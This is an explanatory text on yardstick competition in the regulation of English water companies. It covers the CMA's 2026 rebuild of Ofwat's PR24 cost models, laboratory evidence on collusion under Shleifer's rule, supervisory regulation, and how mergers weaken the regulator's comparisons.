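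Customers pay for long-lived assets over many years, so the regulator has to convert allowed spending into allowed revenue for each year. The CMA's *Final Determinations Volume 6* (2026) explains how. Customers pay for part of the allowed spending straight away, and Ofwat adds the rest to the regulatory capital value (RCV), a running total of investment that customers have yet to pay off. Suppose customers pay for £60 million of the £95.5 million straight away, and the company has an RCV of £1,000 million. The company may collect that £60 million plus a 4% return to investors on the RCV (£40 million), repayment of 4.5% of the RCV (£45 million) and £2 million for tax, a total of £147 million that year.

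### Other causes of a high or low ratio

A cost model uses things the regulator can measure to estimate what a firm's circumstances would make it spend. Any mistake in the estimate ends up in the ratio, where it looks just like a difference in effort. Northumbrian Water (2026) made this objection when it told the CMA that efficiency scores do not solely reflect efficiency.

Some mistakes come from circumstances that the model leaves out. Ofwat's *Expenditure allowances cost adjustment claims* records an example from Anglian Water, which has low leakage. Anglian cited the CMA's finding in an earlier appeal that companies with unusually good leakage results probably spend more than the models reflect. Such a company looks inefficient because the model leaves out the extra spending that keeps its leakage low.

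Other differences between firms' ratios come from how costs are recorded. Suppose the firm at 0.94 in the table classed £6 million of pump repairs as enhancement, while the other firms counted theirs as base costs. Correcting this would raise its ratio to 1.00 and the benchmark to 0.985, and every firm would receive £3 million more.

Deferred maintenance is harder to detect because the accounts can be accurate. If the firm at 0.88 got there by postponing £9 million of pipe replacement, its sustainable ratio is 0.97, which is also the proper benchmark. Because one firm let its pipes age, each of the others loses £1.5 million a year and may have to postpone work of its own. To check for this, a regulator needs to know the condition of the pipes. Ofwat's *Expenditure allowances addressing asset health* reports that its condition data cover around 70% of assets, and the CMA found a lack of robust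 evidence on the subject.

Ofwat suspected that some companies had replaced less than their 2020–25 allowances had paid for, so it reduced their new allowances. The CMA reversed the reductions, reasoning that the earlier settlement had never specified the work, that there was no compelling evidence of gaming, and that companies had substantially overspent their base allowances. In 2026 Ofwat took bids for extra money for ageing assets and had an independent adviser examine whether there was a problem to fix.

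### What the CMA changed on appeal

According to Ofwat's *Common issues on expenditure allowances* (2025), the five companies that appealed raised around a hundred issues about cost allowances. Some companies wanted fairly small changes to the base cost models, such as adding or removing a cost driver. The CMA discarded Ofwat's models and built its own, one for water and one for wastewater.

The CMA's *Base Costs Modelling* (2025), a working paper, sets out the method. The CMA listed the drivers for which there was an economic or engineering reason. Several of these overlap, since a company with more properties also has more pipes, so it merged them into combined indices by principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted combination that captures as much as possible of the variation in the originals. To choose among the remaining drivers, the CMA used an algorithm called LASSO,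 which picks the coefficients that minimise

average of (actual − predicted)² + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients)

The second term is a penalty on complexity that shrinks the coefficients of drivers that contribute little. Drivers whose coefficients shrink to zero drop out. The CMA chose the strength of the penalty, λ, by leaving out one observation at a time and finding the value that gave the best predictions of the omitted observations. It then ran an ordinary regression on the remaining drivers, and repeated the analysis on 5,000 random resamplings of the data to see how much the results varied.

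| Choice | Ofwat | CMA |
|---|---|---|
| Models for water and wastewater | 24 and 7 | 1 and 1 |
| Selection of drivers | Engineering judgement and consultation | Algorithm working from a vetted list |
| Energy prices | Adjustment after modelling | Driver in the model |
| Efficiency benchmark | Upper quartile | Upper quartile |
| Frontier shift | 1.0% a year | 0.7% a year |

The treatment of energy mattered most for the benchmark. Energy prices jumped in the early 2020s, and Ofwat's models had no driver for them, so companies seemed to become less efficient in the years Ofwat used to set the benchmark. If a price shock added 5% to the costs of all seven firms in the example and the predictions stayed the same, the upper quartile would move from 0.955 to about 1.003. The catch-up challenge would disappear, even though no firm was run any better or worse. Any separate allowance for energy would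 then pay companies twice for the same price rise.

With energy prices in the models, companies' efficiency scores were steadier over time and the efficiency challenge was harder. Across the industry, the predictions in the CMA's working paper were 1.5% lower than Ofwat's before the challenge was applied and 7.1% lower afterwards. The two bodies therefore largely agreed about what an average company would spend, and disagreed mainly about how much better a good company had done.

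### How much judgement a benchmark contains

Ofwat and the CMA used largely the same data and chose the same quartile, but Oxera calculates that the CMA's final models would have cut modelled allowances by £3 billion, or 7.2%, if applied across the industry. Fifteen of the 17 units would have received smaller allowances. Thames Water's would have been 14.3% lower and Hafren Dyfrdwy's 9.4% higher.

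The CMA's own figures also changed. The CMA's *Water PR24 price redeterminations* (2025) gives the provisional catch-up challenge of October 2025 as 5.6% for water and 4.0% for wastewater, correcting a report that had swapped the two. Ten weeks later, the working paper's revised models put them at 7% and 6%, according to the Thames Investor Group. The group has an obvious interest in higher allowances, but its objection was reasonable. It argued that in 2020–25 the median company would have needed 13% more than the models predicted for water just to break even, so a further 7% cut was unrealistic. Such a shortfall could mean that the models were too harsh or that the median company was badly run, and we can't tell which from the ratio alone.

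The CMA and Anglian Water disagreed about what makes a cost model good. The CMA put accurate prediction first, but Anglian Water replied that a model which follows past costs closely may lock in past waste. The objection has force, because a model that predicted every company's cost perfectly would give every company a ratio of 1.00 and show no inefficiency. As a safeguard, the CMA admitted only drivers with an engineering or economic rationale, and its models did show more room for savings than Ofwat's. But the estimated coefficients did not always fit the rationale. One provisional coefficient was published with the wrong sign, and the corrected version implied that larger treatment works raise costs, when economies of scale would suggest the opposite. The CMA argued that individual coefficients deserve limited weight when drivers are closely correlated. That does little to help a company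 understand its target, and Thames Water complained that the method gave companies no stable, well-understood benchmark to work towards.

The CMA had taken nearly the opposite view in a 2015 appeal by Bristol Water, when, as Oxera recounts, it found Ofwat's models too statistical and too hard to interpret in operational terms. Ofwat rebuilt its approach on the CMA's principles. The CMA largely upheld that approach in the next round of appeals, then replaced it in 2026. The new method may not last either, since the government plans to rely less on such models.

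Better statistics also did not settle where to set the benchmark. Northumbrian argued that the CMA's models fitted the past too closely to justify an upper-quartile target, and noted that PR24 mostly used the median for enhancement projects. Ofwat answered that regulators in many sectors use the upper quartile, and that it would be inconsistent to relax the target while claiming that the models had improved. Ofwat's argument has merit because a better model leaves less noise in the gap, but it does not show that the upper quartile is the right benchmark. The CMA kept the upper quartile because it judged that this protected customers without endangering the service.

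Regulators must also judge when a gap in costs should not count as inefficiency. South East Water argued that physical constraints force it to run small treatment works, which cost more per litre. The CMA ran a second regression to test whether the part of companies' costs that a baseline model could not explain was related to the size of their works. It found a clear relationship and increased South East's allowance to cover spending that would otherwise have looked like waste. The CMA also allowed Southern Water's claim for the cost of treating sewage from coastal populations and Anglian's for replacing failed meter boxes, both of which it had provisionally refused. It rejected four other claims for lack of evidence.

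On their own, the new models lowered the five companies' base allowances by about £550 million. Successful claims, more money for pipe and meter replacement, and a less demanding frontier shift restored nearly all of it, leaving final base allowances of £14,492 million, only 0.2% below Ofwat's £14,524 million. The effect varied by company. Northumbrian, whose modelled costs fell furthest, was the only one to finish with less revenue than Ofwat had given it, although the CMA had also held back £147 million for one of the company's projects until the costs were clearer.

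## How comparison fails even when there are peers

The dispute over PR24 was about how to interpret the companies' costs, but a yardstick can fail even when the regulator interprets every figure correctly. Firms may collude to keep their costs high, in which case the figures are close together and stop falling. They may also hold back investments that would help one another, which is harder to detect because accounts don't record projects that nobody started. If all the firms do badly in the same way, comparing them won't reveal the problem, and the regulator has to learn of it from another source, such as the state of the rivers.

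### Keeping costs high together

In the worked example of Shleifer's rule, companies make zero profit whether they all stay at a unit cost of £20 or all cut it to £10, so they have no financial reason to prefer either outcome. But cutting costs is hard work, and managers do it because they fear another company will do it first. If each company could trust the others to stay at £20, none would need to make the effort. Shleifer called this an important limitation of his scheme.

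Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2004), in *Collusion under Yardstick Competition*, tested how serious the limitation is by having students at Tilburg University play the part of regulated monopolies. Each student ran a firm that was the only supplier in its region, and chose a unit cost c between 0 and 25 and then a price p no higher than the regulator's cap. The firm sold 34 − p/2 units, and the student earned

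(p − c)(34 − p/2) + 40c − c²

The first part is the firm's profit. The rest, 40c − c², stands for the comfort that managers get from not having to economise, and it is greatest at a unit cost of 20. If we also count customers' interests, the best unit cost is 4.

The experimenters compared two rules. Sixteen pairs of students played under Shleifer's rule, which set each firm's cap at the other firm's unit cost. The other 13 pairs played under an averaging rule, which set both caps at the average of the two unit costs, so a firm's own cost counted for half of its cap. Every pair stayed together for 50 rounds and knew this from the start.

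Two students who both chose a unit cost of 20 earned 400 points each per round under either rule. Under Shleifer's rule, a student could cheat by dropping to 8, which earned 544 points for that round and left the partner with 40. If the partner then competed and both ended up at the efficient cost of 4, each would earn only 144 points a round from then on. The cheater would therefore gain an extra 144 points once and lose 256 in every later round. Under the averaging rule, competition lowered the unit cost only to 13.1, where each student still earned 353 points, so a cheater would gain 41.1 points once and lose 47.0 in every later round.

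Economists summarise such a choice by asking how impatient a player must be before cheating pays. In an endless game, collusion can last as long as the player's discount rate per round is no higher than

r = (payoff from colluding − payoff from competing) / (payoff from cheating − payoff from colluding)

This comes to 1.78 under Shleifer's rule and 1.14 under the averaging rule. A student would still do best to collude under Shleifer's rule if they valued a point in the next round at only 36% of a point now, whereas under the averaging rule they would have to value it at 47% or more. Shleifer's rule, which works better when firms compete, therefore also gives them more reason to collude.

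| | Shleifer's rule | Averaging rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost if the firms compete | 4 | 13.1 |
| Predicted welfare if they compete | 100% | 91% |
| Welfare if they collude fully | 73% | 73% |
| Welfare in the experiment | 76% | 88% |
| Average number of rounds of full collusion, out of 50 | 27.3 | 11.3 |
| Pairs that never colluded fully | 19% | Over 60% |
| Pairs that colluded fully in more than half the rounds | 56% | Under 20% |

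Welfare here is the combined benefit to customers and firms as a share of the maximum possible. Unit costs began at about 13 under both rules and rose slowly. By round 40 the average under Shleifer's rule had reached 18.4, and hardly anyone chose the efficient cost of 4. Collusion weakened only near the end, although theory predicts that it will unravel when players know which round is the last.

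Potters and colleagues found no sign that students punished cheating by competing in every later round. Instead, students tended to move towards their partner's last choice, more strongly under Shleifer's rule. Under that rule, the student with the lower cost raised it by an average of 2.7 in the next round, compared with 1.3 under the averaging rule. This may be because raising one's cost under Shleifer's rule raises only the partner's cap, so the partner can read it as an offer to cooperate. Under the averaging rule, it also raises one's own cap, so it could be self-interest.

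The students were in pairs, ran identical firms and saw the results at once, whereas England's 16 water companies differ a good deal and learn their new targets every five years. The students' behavior therefore does not show that utilities collude as readily. Regulators have applied yardsticks to energy networks in the Netherlands and Spain, railways in Japan and buses in Norway. In several such cases firms became more efficient or prices fell, though other attempts were less successful.

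Adding firms protects against collusion less reliably than one might expect. A large group is harder to coordinate, but under the averaging rule each firm's own cost also carries less weight, so competition becomes fiercer and firms have more to gain by colluding. With ten firms and the same formulas, competition would bring the unit cost down to about 6.1, and the threshold r would rise from 1.14 to 1.59. *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition* (2017), a study of a yardstick that sets one price for all firms, likewise concludes that adding firms of the same size may make collusion easier, and its laboratory experiment suggests an even stronger effect than the theory predicts. Differences in size should make collusion harder, but regulators most want to compare similar firms.

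The students could not make binding agreements. *Collusion-proof yardstick competition* (Tangerås, 2002) considers firms that can. These firms sign a secret contract before they learn their own costs and cannot communicate afterwards. Tangerås finds that collusion then harms society only if the firms can commit to paying one another. This is plausible because a joint plan may require one firm to accept a loss for the other's benefit, which it has no reason to do without a promise of compensation. The students managed without side payments because they could return a favour in the next round.

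Tangerås also finds that the benefit of the yardstick vanishes as the firms' private information becomes almost perfectly correlated. Without collusion, closer correlation helps the regulator, as in the reporting scheme described earlier, where it allowed smaller penalties. The difference probably comes from the ban on communication. Firms whose costs are only loosely related may fail to match their reports, because neither can be sure of the other's cost. When costs move almost in step, each firm can infer the other's cost from its own, so both can follow the plan without talking. The regulator then in effect faces a single firm with private information about its cost.

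A regulator can design payments that make collusion unprofitable, but must then accept greater inefficiency from low-productivity firms. How much society loses depends on the details of the model. An earlier version of the work, Tangerås (1999), contrasts its result with Laffont and Martimort's, in which the loss from collusion disappears as correlation becomes perfect.

Potters and colleagues report that when the Dutch energy regulator considered both rules in 2001, it recognised that Shleifer's rule removes each supplier's own incentive to manipulate the figures but leaves suppliers with that incentive as a group. Collusion is difficult to detect from cost data alone, because colluding students in the experiment kept their costs close together and competing firms in Shleifer's model also end up with identical costs. A sudden fall in costs when firms expect the comparison to end would be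 more suspicious, since costs in the experiment fell in the last few rounds.

### Improvements that also help rivals

A company can weaken the yardstick without colluding with its neighbours. Suppose it develops a better way to find leaks, and they copy it. Their unit costs fall, and Armstrong and Sappington point out that under Shleifer's rule this lowers the price the company itself may charge.

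In a hypothetical example, a project costs £80 and cuts the company's unit cost by £1. The company sells 100 units, so it saves £100. The table shows the company's gain or loss for different amounts of copying, first under a fixed price cap and then under Shleifer's rule.

| Fall in every other company's unit cost | Saving for each other company | Result under a fixed cap | Result under Shleifer's rule |
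|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | +£20 | +£20 |
| 25p | £25 | +£20 | −£5 |
| 50p | £50 | +£20 | −£30 |
| £1 | £100 | +£20 | −£80 |

The more useful the project is to the industry, the less the company wants to carry it out. With ten companies and a spillover of 50p, the project would cost £80 and save the companies £550 in total, but the company that paid for it would lose £30. A regulator that knew about the project could fund it separately, but it would have to judge the proposal on its merits, which the yardstick was meant to make unnecessary.

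Dalen (1998) showed in *Yardstick Competition and Investment Incentives* that the damage depends on the kind of investment. His model assumes that the regulator cannot commit to a contract before firms invest. Compared with regulating each firm individually, the yardstick then strengthens the incentive for firm-specific investment, such as reorganising a firm's own depots, but weakens the incentive for investment that benefits the whole industry, such as a new treatment method. Industry-wide investment suffers because an improvement that all firms enjoy shows up in all their figures, so the regulator can see it and take the gain away through lower prices. The gain from an improvement at one firm is harder to infer from the others' results.

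Sobel (1999), in *A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition*, goes further and shows that a regulator may do better with less information. The company in the earlier example, with a unit cost of £20, can spend £500 to bring that down to £10, cutting its running costs from £2,000 to £1,000. Shleifer's regulator promises to cover the £500. Suppose instead that a regulator cannot promise this and will pay only the running costs it can observe or infer after the money is spent. If it can infer from comparisons that a modernised company can run on £1,000, it will pay £1,000 and the company will lose its £500. The company foresees this and doesn't modernise, so the public goes on paying £2,000.

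If the regulator had no comparative data, it would be unsure what a modernised company needs and would leave it with £1,600. The company would spend £1,500 in total, so it would modernise and make £100, and the public would save £400. Armstrong and Sappington conclude more generally from Dalen and Sobel that giving a regulator the power to use a yardstick can leave society worse off if spillovers exist and the regulator cannot limit in advance how it will use the yardstick to take firms' profits.

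This seems to contradict *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, where comparison made a lack of commitment harmless. Both results can probably stand, because comparison can reveal what firms already know without any long-term promise, but it gives a firm no reason to build something if the regulator will later refuse to pay for it. British regulators make a kind of promise through the regulatory capital value, but it protects spending on pipes and pumps better than it protects a company whose ideas reduce everyone's costs.

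Comparison can also affect incentives when no formula connects one firm's price to another's costs. Meyer and Vickers studied such implicit comparisons in 1997. When a firm does well, its regulator tends to conclude that the firm's circumstances are easy and set it a harder target, which discourages the firm from doing well. Economists call this the ratchet effect. What the regulator learns from other firms can make its reaction stronger or weaker.

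Suppose that half of the unexplained variation in firms' costs comes from lasting circumstances and half from luck that changes each year. A regulator that can see only one firm would attribute half of any surprising saving to lasting circumstances, and cut the firm's next target by 50p for every £1 saved. If it can also see a second firm with similar luck but unrelated circumstances (a correlation of 0.8 for luck and zero for circumstances), it can filter out much of the luck. It is then more confident that the rest of the first firm's saving will last, and cuts the target by about 60p. If the firms instead share circumstances but not luck, the regulator can learn a good deal about the first firm's circumstances from the second firm's costs, so it puts less weight on the first firm's own result and cuts the target by only about 40p.

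Removing shared luck from the comparison helps a firm within one price period, because a hard winter no longer counts against it, but it can weaken the firm's incentives over several periods. A regulator could avoid this by promising in advance how it will set later targets.

### When every firm does badly

A yardstick ranks firms against each other, so even the top firm may be inefficient. In the earlier example of seven companies with predicted costs of £100 million, suppose every company wasted a fifth of its spending. The regulator would have fitted its predictions to those wasteful costs, so the ratios would still run from 0.88 to 1.10 and the upper quartile would still be 0.955. The catch-up challenge would require the less efficient companies only to match the better ones, whose costs include the same proportion of waste. Adding a frontier shift helps a little, but it starts from the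 best companies' existing efficiency.

Underinvestment can go unnoticed in the same way. If every company postpones pipe replacement, low spending becomes normal, and a company that catches up looks inefficient. Firms that use the same methods or suppliers, whether water companies or AI developers, are especially likely to share a weakness.

Ofwat compared English water companies for years, and there was always an upper quartile. Yet in *Reforming the water sector* (2026), the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee concluded that the industry relies too much on sewer overflows, has many pollution incidents and interrupts supplies too often. The committee had examined all the major water and sewerage companies in England, along with South East Water, between January 2025 and April 2026. In an earlier report, it had concluded that the sector had "lost sight of its purpose".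 None of these judgements required a ranking, because the committee was asking whether the service was acceptable rather than which company provided it best.

The record is mixed. Bathing water has become cleaner since privatisation in 1989, and the nine large water and sewerage companies improved on a range of the Environment Agency's compliance measures between 2011 and 2024. The committee thinks that drinking water works relatively well. This makes it hard to blame the yardstick for the failures. MPs also criticised inspection and enforcement, and companies always faced other rules besides Ofwat's comparisons. Pollution permits, for instance, set absolute limits but did not prevent the pollution. The evidence supports the narrower point that an industry can produce respectable rankings for years while much of its service is poor.

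### A team for each company

The government appointed the Independent Water Commission, chaired by Sir Jon Cunliffe, in 2024 to recommend reforms. Its final report, published on 21 July 2025, proposed simpler regulation, regional water authorities and a single new regulator to combine the work of Ofwat and the environmental and drinking water regulators. It also proposed a supervisory approach, in which the regulator works much more closely with each company. In *A new vision for water*, their white paper of 20 January 2026, ministers accepted many of the recommendations and complained that the existing model "relies too heavily on industry-wide benchmarking and economic modelling".

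Under supervisory regulation, a team studies one company closely and judges it on its own circumstances. The firm at 1.08 in the earlier table spends 8% more than predicted, so a regulator relying on the benchmark would cut its allowance. A supervisory team would find out why it spends more. Its engineers might visit the works and find old pumps, in which case a cut would make matters worse, or they might find two crews doing the work of one. The team can also investigate whether the firm at 0.88 is efficient or is neglecting its pipes.

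Supervision can therefore catch failures that a ranking misses. A team that knows how fast a company's mains are deteriorating can object to the rate of replacement even if every other company replaces its mains just as slowly. It can also consider local conditions that a statistical model leaves out. But the company still knows more than the team and will supply most of what the team learns. The committee wants clear standards for how much inspection to expect and better verification of companies' data, which suggests that it does not think closer contact will be enough.

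Closer contact also brings a danger of regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. Even without bribery, supervisors who deal with the same managers every week, depend on them for information and may one day want to work for them can gradually come to see the company's problems as those managers do. The Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee tentatively supported the new regulator but was particularly concerned about capture and a lack of checks on the regulator's powers. It asked for strict recruitment rules, audits by Defra (the environment department), independent analysis from the regional water authorities and full publication of the regulator's decisions. It also wanted full oversight of the appointments of the chair and chief executive.

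The committee also wants the regulator to impose a turnaround plan quickly on a failing company, rather than ever larger fines. A credible threat of special administration, in which an administrator takes over the company and keeps the service running, would back the plan. Supervisors who know a company well may find that threat harder to carry out, since they will have spent years discussing its difficulties and may have approved the plan that failed.

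A close supervisor may also be tempted to take away too much of what the company saves. A team that discovers a saving can remove it from the next allowance, and a company that expects this has less reason to make the saving or to let the team find it. A yardstick, by contrast, bases the target mainly on what other companies do. Supervision gives the regulator more knowledge of the company, and Sobel found that a regulator with more knowledge may do harm if it lacks the power to commit.

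### Keeping benchmarks beside supervision

These weaknesses are a good argument for keeping some comparison. A captured team may accept a company's explanation for every overspend, but it will have more trouble justifying its decision to colleagues if the company spends 10% more than similar companies and the figures are public. Even if the benchmark doesn't set the price, senior staff can use it to choose which decisions to review. A team that accepts the difference can publish its reasons, and outsiders can check them against the other companies' figures.

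Comparison also helps an honest team. The CMA could test South East Water's claim about small treatment works because it had data from the whole industry. A team that studied only South East Water could have confirmed that the works were small, but would have struggled to work out how much extra they should cost. If the new regulator had 16 teams that each judged a company solely on its own circumstances, every team would face the same problem as an overseer with only one firm, even though the regulator could compare companies across the industry.

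Supervision can in turn improve the comparison. Teams that inspect pipes and read maintenance records can discover whether a low-cost company is well run or is creating problems for later, and whether two companies record the same repair in different accounts. The regulator could then correct the figures before using them as a benchmark. It would still need absolute standards for matters such as pollution and supply interruptions, because neither a well-adjusted ranking nor a sympathetic supervisor's judgment can establish how much sewage in a river is acceptable.

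England has not settled how far it will go in this direction. When the committee reported in November 2026, the government was still expected to publish a transition plan and then present a Water Bill to Parliament. The committee wants the new regulatory framework in place by 2030.

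## Measuring what is lost as comparators disappear

A regulator needs enough separate companies to calculate its benchmarks, and every merger removes one. Competition authorities usually worry that a merger will stop two rivals competing for customers. Water companies in England and Wales do not compete for households, so since privatisation in 1989 the legal test has been whether a merger would prejudice Ofwat's ability to compare them. Companies and officials have therefore had to estimate the value of a comparator in each case.

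The CMA's *Water and sewerage mergers* (2015) explains the special regime, which applies when the target and a water company that the buyer already owns each have a turnover above £10 million. Until November 2015, every such merger went to an in-depth inquiry. The CMA can now clear a merger at a shorter first stage, after asking for Ofwat's opinion, if it believes that the merger is unlikely to harm Ofwat's ability to compare companies or that benefits to customers outweigh the harm. It can also accept binding undertakings from the buyer instead of holding an in-depth inquiry. The test will at least need new wording if the planned single regulator replaces Ofwat.

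Most of the argument in recent cases has been about whether a merger makes Ofwat's statistical models less precise and whether it shifts the efficiency benchmark. The CMA declines to name a minimum number of comparators, because the harm depends on which company disappears. But it expects each successive merger to do more harm than the last, other things being equal.

### What Ofwat uses comparisons for

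According to Ofwat, comparisons between water companies determine over 80% of their costs and around 70% of the prices customers pay. The most important use of these comparisons is setting cost allowances. The CMA warns that if a merger makes them less reliable, companies may expect future price caps to depend more on their own costs, which would give them less reason to cut those costs. The regulator would then be moving back towards rate-of-return regulation.

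Ofwat also uses comparisons to set service targets. In its 2019 price review (PR19), it set targets for supply interruptions, sewage flooding inside homes and pollution incidents at the upper quartile of what companies forecast. Losing a company that does well on one of these measures can make that target easier for every other company. A merger can also hide differences in service between two companies by averaging their results. *Our response to CMA's consultation*, by the water customer body CCW, points out that SES Water performs well on leakage while South West Water, which has the same owner, is below average.

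Between price reviews, Ofwat compares companies to decide whether a failure was avoidable. When a hard freeze ended in March 2018, pipes burst and more than 200,000 customers in England and Wales lost their water for over four hours. Ofwat found that some companies had prepared well and others badly, and it required four of them to submit externally audited plans for improvement. Without the well-prepared companies for comparison, Ofwat would have found it much harder to reject the weather as an excuse.

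Comparators also help spread good practice. In 2020 Ofwat reviewed how well companies supported competition in the parts of the industry that allow it. It sent each company a letter about its strengths and weaknesses, and encouraged companies to read one another's letters. A merger can remove a company whose different approach others might have copied. It can also remove one of two similar companies, which the regulator needs in order to compare performance under similar circumstances.

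The number of useful comparators varies with the task. In 2015 Ofwat had 18 for water but only 10 for sewerage. For one part of its estimate of investors' required return in PR19, it compared only Severn Trent and United Utilities, because they were the only listed companies focused almost entirely on water. A merger that barely affects the cost models could therefore leave another comparison with a single company.

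### A shift in the benchmark

In the earlier example of seven firms, the ratios of actual to predicted cost run from 0.88 to 1.10 and the upper quartile is 0.955. The table shows how the benchmark changes if a firm disappears or merges, with the predictions held fixed. It also shows the allowance per £100 million of predicted cost.

| Change | Upper quartile | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.955 | £95.5m |
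| The firm at 0.88 disappears | 0.9775 | £97.75m |
| The firm at 1.10 disappears | 0.9475 | £94.75m |
| The firms at 0.88 and 1.10 merge as equals, giving 0.99 | 0.975 | £97.5m |
| The firm at 0.88 merges with the firm at 1.08, which is a quarter of its size, giving 0.92 | 0.9475 | £94.75m |

If the best firm disappears, each of the other six may collect £2.25 million more a year, although none of them has changed. If the worst disappears, each must manage with £0.75 million less. Customers seem to gain from this reduction, but the regulator has learned nothing new about what good management can achieve.

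In the last row of the table, the benchmark tightens even though the best firm's ratio worsens from 0.88 to 0.92. A similar result arose in a dispute over SES Water, which serves about 750,000 people south of London. Pennon, the owner of South West Water, bought it in January 2024. The CMA's *Completed Acquisition by Pennon Group Plc of Sumisho Osaka Gas Water UK* (2024) records that Oxera, Pennon's adviser, found that the benchmark became stricter in 80–90% of the scenarios it modelled. Ofwat attributed this to the formula. With 17 companies, the upper quartile is the fifth most efficient company. With 16, it lies a quarter of the way from the fifth to the fourth, so the benchmark becomes stricter even if no company has improved.

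Ofwat was right about the formula, but its own preferred method is also one-sided. In PR19 it used the fourth most efficient company as its water benchmark. When companies merge and their ratios are averaged, the fourth-place ratio can stay the same or get worse but cannot improve, so this method, unlike a quartile, can never make a merger look helpful. Ofwat did accept that the risk of serious harm to the benchmark was not high in this case, because SES is small compared with South West Water.

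Companies and regulators argue about the ranking because moving the benchmark by one place can change allowances substantially. Ofwat calculates that the catch-up challenge in PR19 reduced companies' allowances by about £1.2 billion. Using the next company down as the benchmark, in both water and wastewater, would have reduced the challenge to about £450 million and raised allowances by £750 million. This is not an estimate of the harm from any merger, and a merger of water suppliers would not change the wastewater benchmark.

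Estimates of harm also depend on what would have happened without the merger. The simplest method, the static approach, recalculates the last price review as if the companies had already merged. A forward-looking approach assigns probabilities to companies rising or falling in the rankings at later reviews. When Pennon bought Bristol Water in June 2021, both sides found that the merger increased companies' allowances under the static approach, assuming no savings. They disagreed about the forward-looking approach, as the CMA's *Completed acquisition by Pennon Group plc of Bristol Water Holdings UK Limited* explains. Allowances fell in at least 90% of Oxera's scenarios. Ofwat objected that the method assumed companies would often end up below the benchmark, so that a merger would usually remove a poor performer, as in the third row of the table. After changing some of the assumptions, Ofwat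 found that allowances would rise.

Ofwat attributed at least 90% of the gap between the two results to the number of comparators. Oxera used 16, leaving out the tiny Welsh company Hafren Dyfrdwy and its predecessor, Dee Valley, which Ofwat included. The CMA considered both choices reasonable. It was less happy with the probabilities the models gave to a repeat of PR19, when South West Water was in the upper quartile, Bristol was not, and a merged company would have fallen outside it. Oxera's model put the chance of this pattern recurring at the next review below 20% and Ofwat's put it below 30%, although Oxera and Ofwat agreed that rankings tend to persist.

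The CMA left the figures out of its published decision because they were commercially confidential, but we would probably have learned little from them. Treating one small company differently can turn an estimated benefit into a loss, so the estimate is too unreliable to decide the case. The CMA concluded only that there was a realistic prospect of harm.

When Severn Trent bid for Dee Valley in 2016, the company and the regulator agreed that the loss from having one fewer comparator would be small. Severn Trent had a regulated turnover of £1,506 million and Dee Valley £25.4 million. According to the CMA's *Anticipated acquisition by Severn Trent Plc of Dee Valley Group plc* (2016), Severn Trent's highest estimate of the cost to customers from a weaker benchmark for wholesale costs was £3.3 million over 30 years, and it estimated no harm in every other scenario. The highest estimates for household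 retail costs and supply interruptions were £3.5 million and £0.4 million, each over five years. The CMA suspected that an error had inflated the retail figure but did not correct it, because even the uncorrected figure was too small to matter.

### A loss of precision

A regulator with fewer companies to compare also knows less about how circumstances affect cost. The simplest way to measure this loss is to count the companies. In basic statistics, the uncertainty of an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of independent observations, so going from 17 companies to 16 increases it by about 3%, from 10 to 9 by about 5%, and from 3 to 2 by about 22%. Ofwat and Oxera used this method for the SES merger and agreed on a loss of between 0 and 5%.

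The CMA reports that Oxera found the cost models' confidence intervals, the ranges of uncertainty around their estimates, became 5–10% narrower on average when the merged company replaced the two original ones. The models therefore appeared more precise despite having one fewer company. Ofwat looked instead at the prediction for each company in each model and found that precision worsened in 50–60% of cases.

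The example of the seven firms shows how losing a company can seem to improve precision. If the firms at 0.88 and 1.10 merge as equals, their combined ratio is 0.99, so one ordinary result replaces the two most unusual ones. The standard deviation of the ratios, a measure of their spread, falls from about 0.078 to 0.049. Even with one firm fewer, the estimated uncertainty of the average falls by about a third. But the difference between 0.88 and 1.10 was the regulator's best clue that one firm was wasting money or that the model had missed something. The CMA made the same point about similar companies with very different costs, and gave more weight to the simple count. A weakness of the count is that it implies some harm from every merger and does not distinguish a valuable comparator from a useless one.

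A third method measures the variety among companies. To estimate how population density affects costs, a regulator needs companies with different densities. If all the remaining companies had the same density, the regulator could not estimate its effect, however much data it collected. In the Dee Valley case, Severn Trent checked the 18 variables in Ofwat's water models and found that the merger reduced the variation between companies by more than 10% for three of them. One was the share of homes with low water pressure, where Dee Valley stood out because it performed badly. Ofwat thought this made the company less useful as a benchmark, and the CMA agreed that the overall loss of precision was not significant.

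The loss of Bristol as a comparator was harder to dismiss because Ofwat expected to lose information about density, which it regards as one of the main causes of cost differences. Pennon had focused on the industry's total allowance, but Ofwat argued that the total can stay the same while individual allowances become less accurate. If errors in the models give one company £5 million too much and another £5 million too little, the total is still correct, but the first company's customers overpay and the second company may put off necessary work. The CMA ran its own statistical tests and found that the merger did little damage to the models' general performance, but it still expected material changes in some companies' allowances.

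None of these methods gives a reliable monetary value for the lost precision. The CMA acknowledged this in the Dee Valley case, where it relied partly on the loss being no greater than in a merger it had cleared the year before.

### From blocking mergers to separating accounts

The authorities' remedies have changed considerably. Several earlier cases in the table come from *Vivendi Water UK PLC and First Aqua (JV Co) Limited*, a summary of the 2002 inquiry by the law firm CMS.

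| Proposed merger | Harm to comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lyonnaise des Eaux and Northumbrian Water, 1995 | Yes | Approved with a 15% price cut over six years |
| Severn Trent or Wessex Water with South West Water, 1996 | Serious | Both bids blocked |
| Vivendi and SAUR with Mid Kent, 2000 | Substantial | Blocked |
| Vivendi with Southern Water, through First Aqua, 2002 | Yes for water, none for sewerage | Inquiry recommended approval if Vivendi sold a stake in another company |
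| Severn Trent and Dee Valley, 2016 | Too small to count | Cleared without conditions |
| Pennon and Bristol Water, 2022 | Realistic prospect | Cleared with separate data and price controls |
| Pennon and SES Water, 2024 | Realistic prospect | Cleared with separate data and other promises |

The 1995 price cut compensated customers of the merging companies but did not replace the comparator the regulator had lost. A year later, the inquiry into the bids for South West Water reasoned that a takeover would permanently harm regulation in return for temporary benefits to customers. There were then only ten sewerage companies, and the regulator already had difficulty comparing their efficiency.

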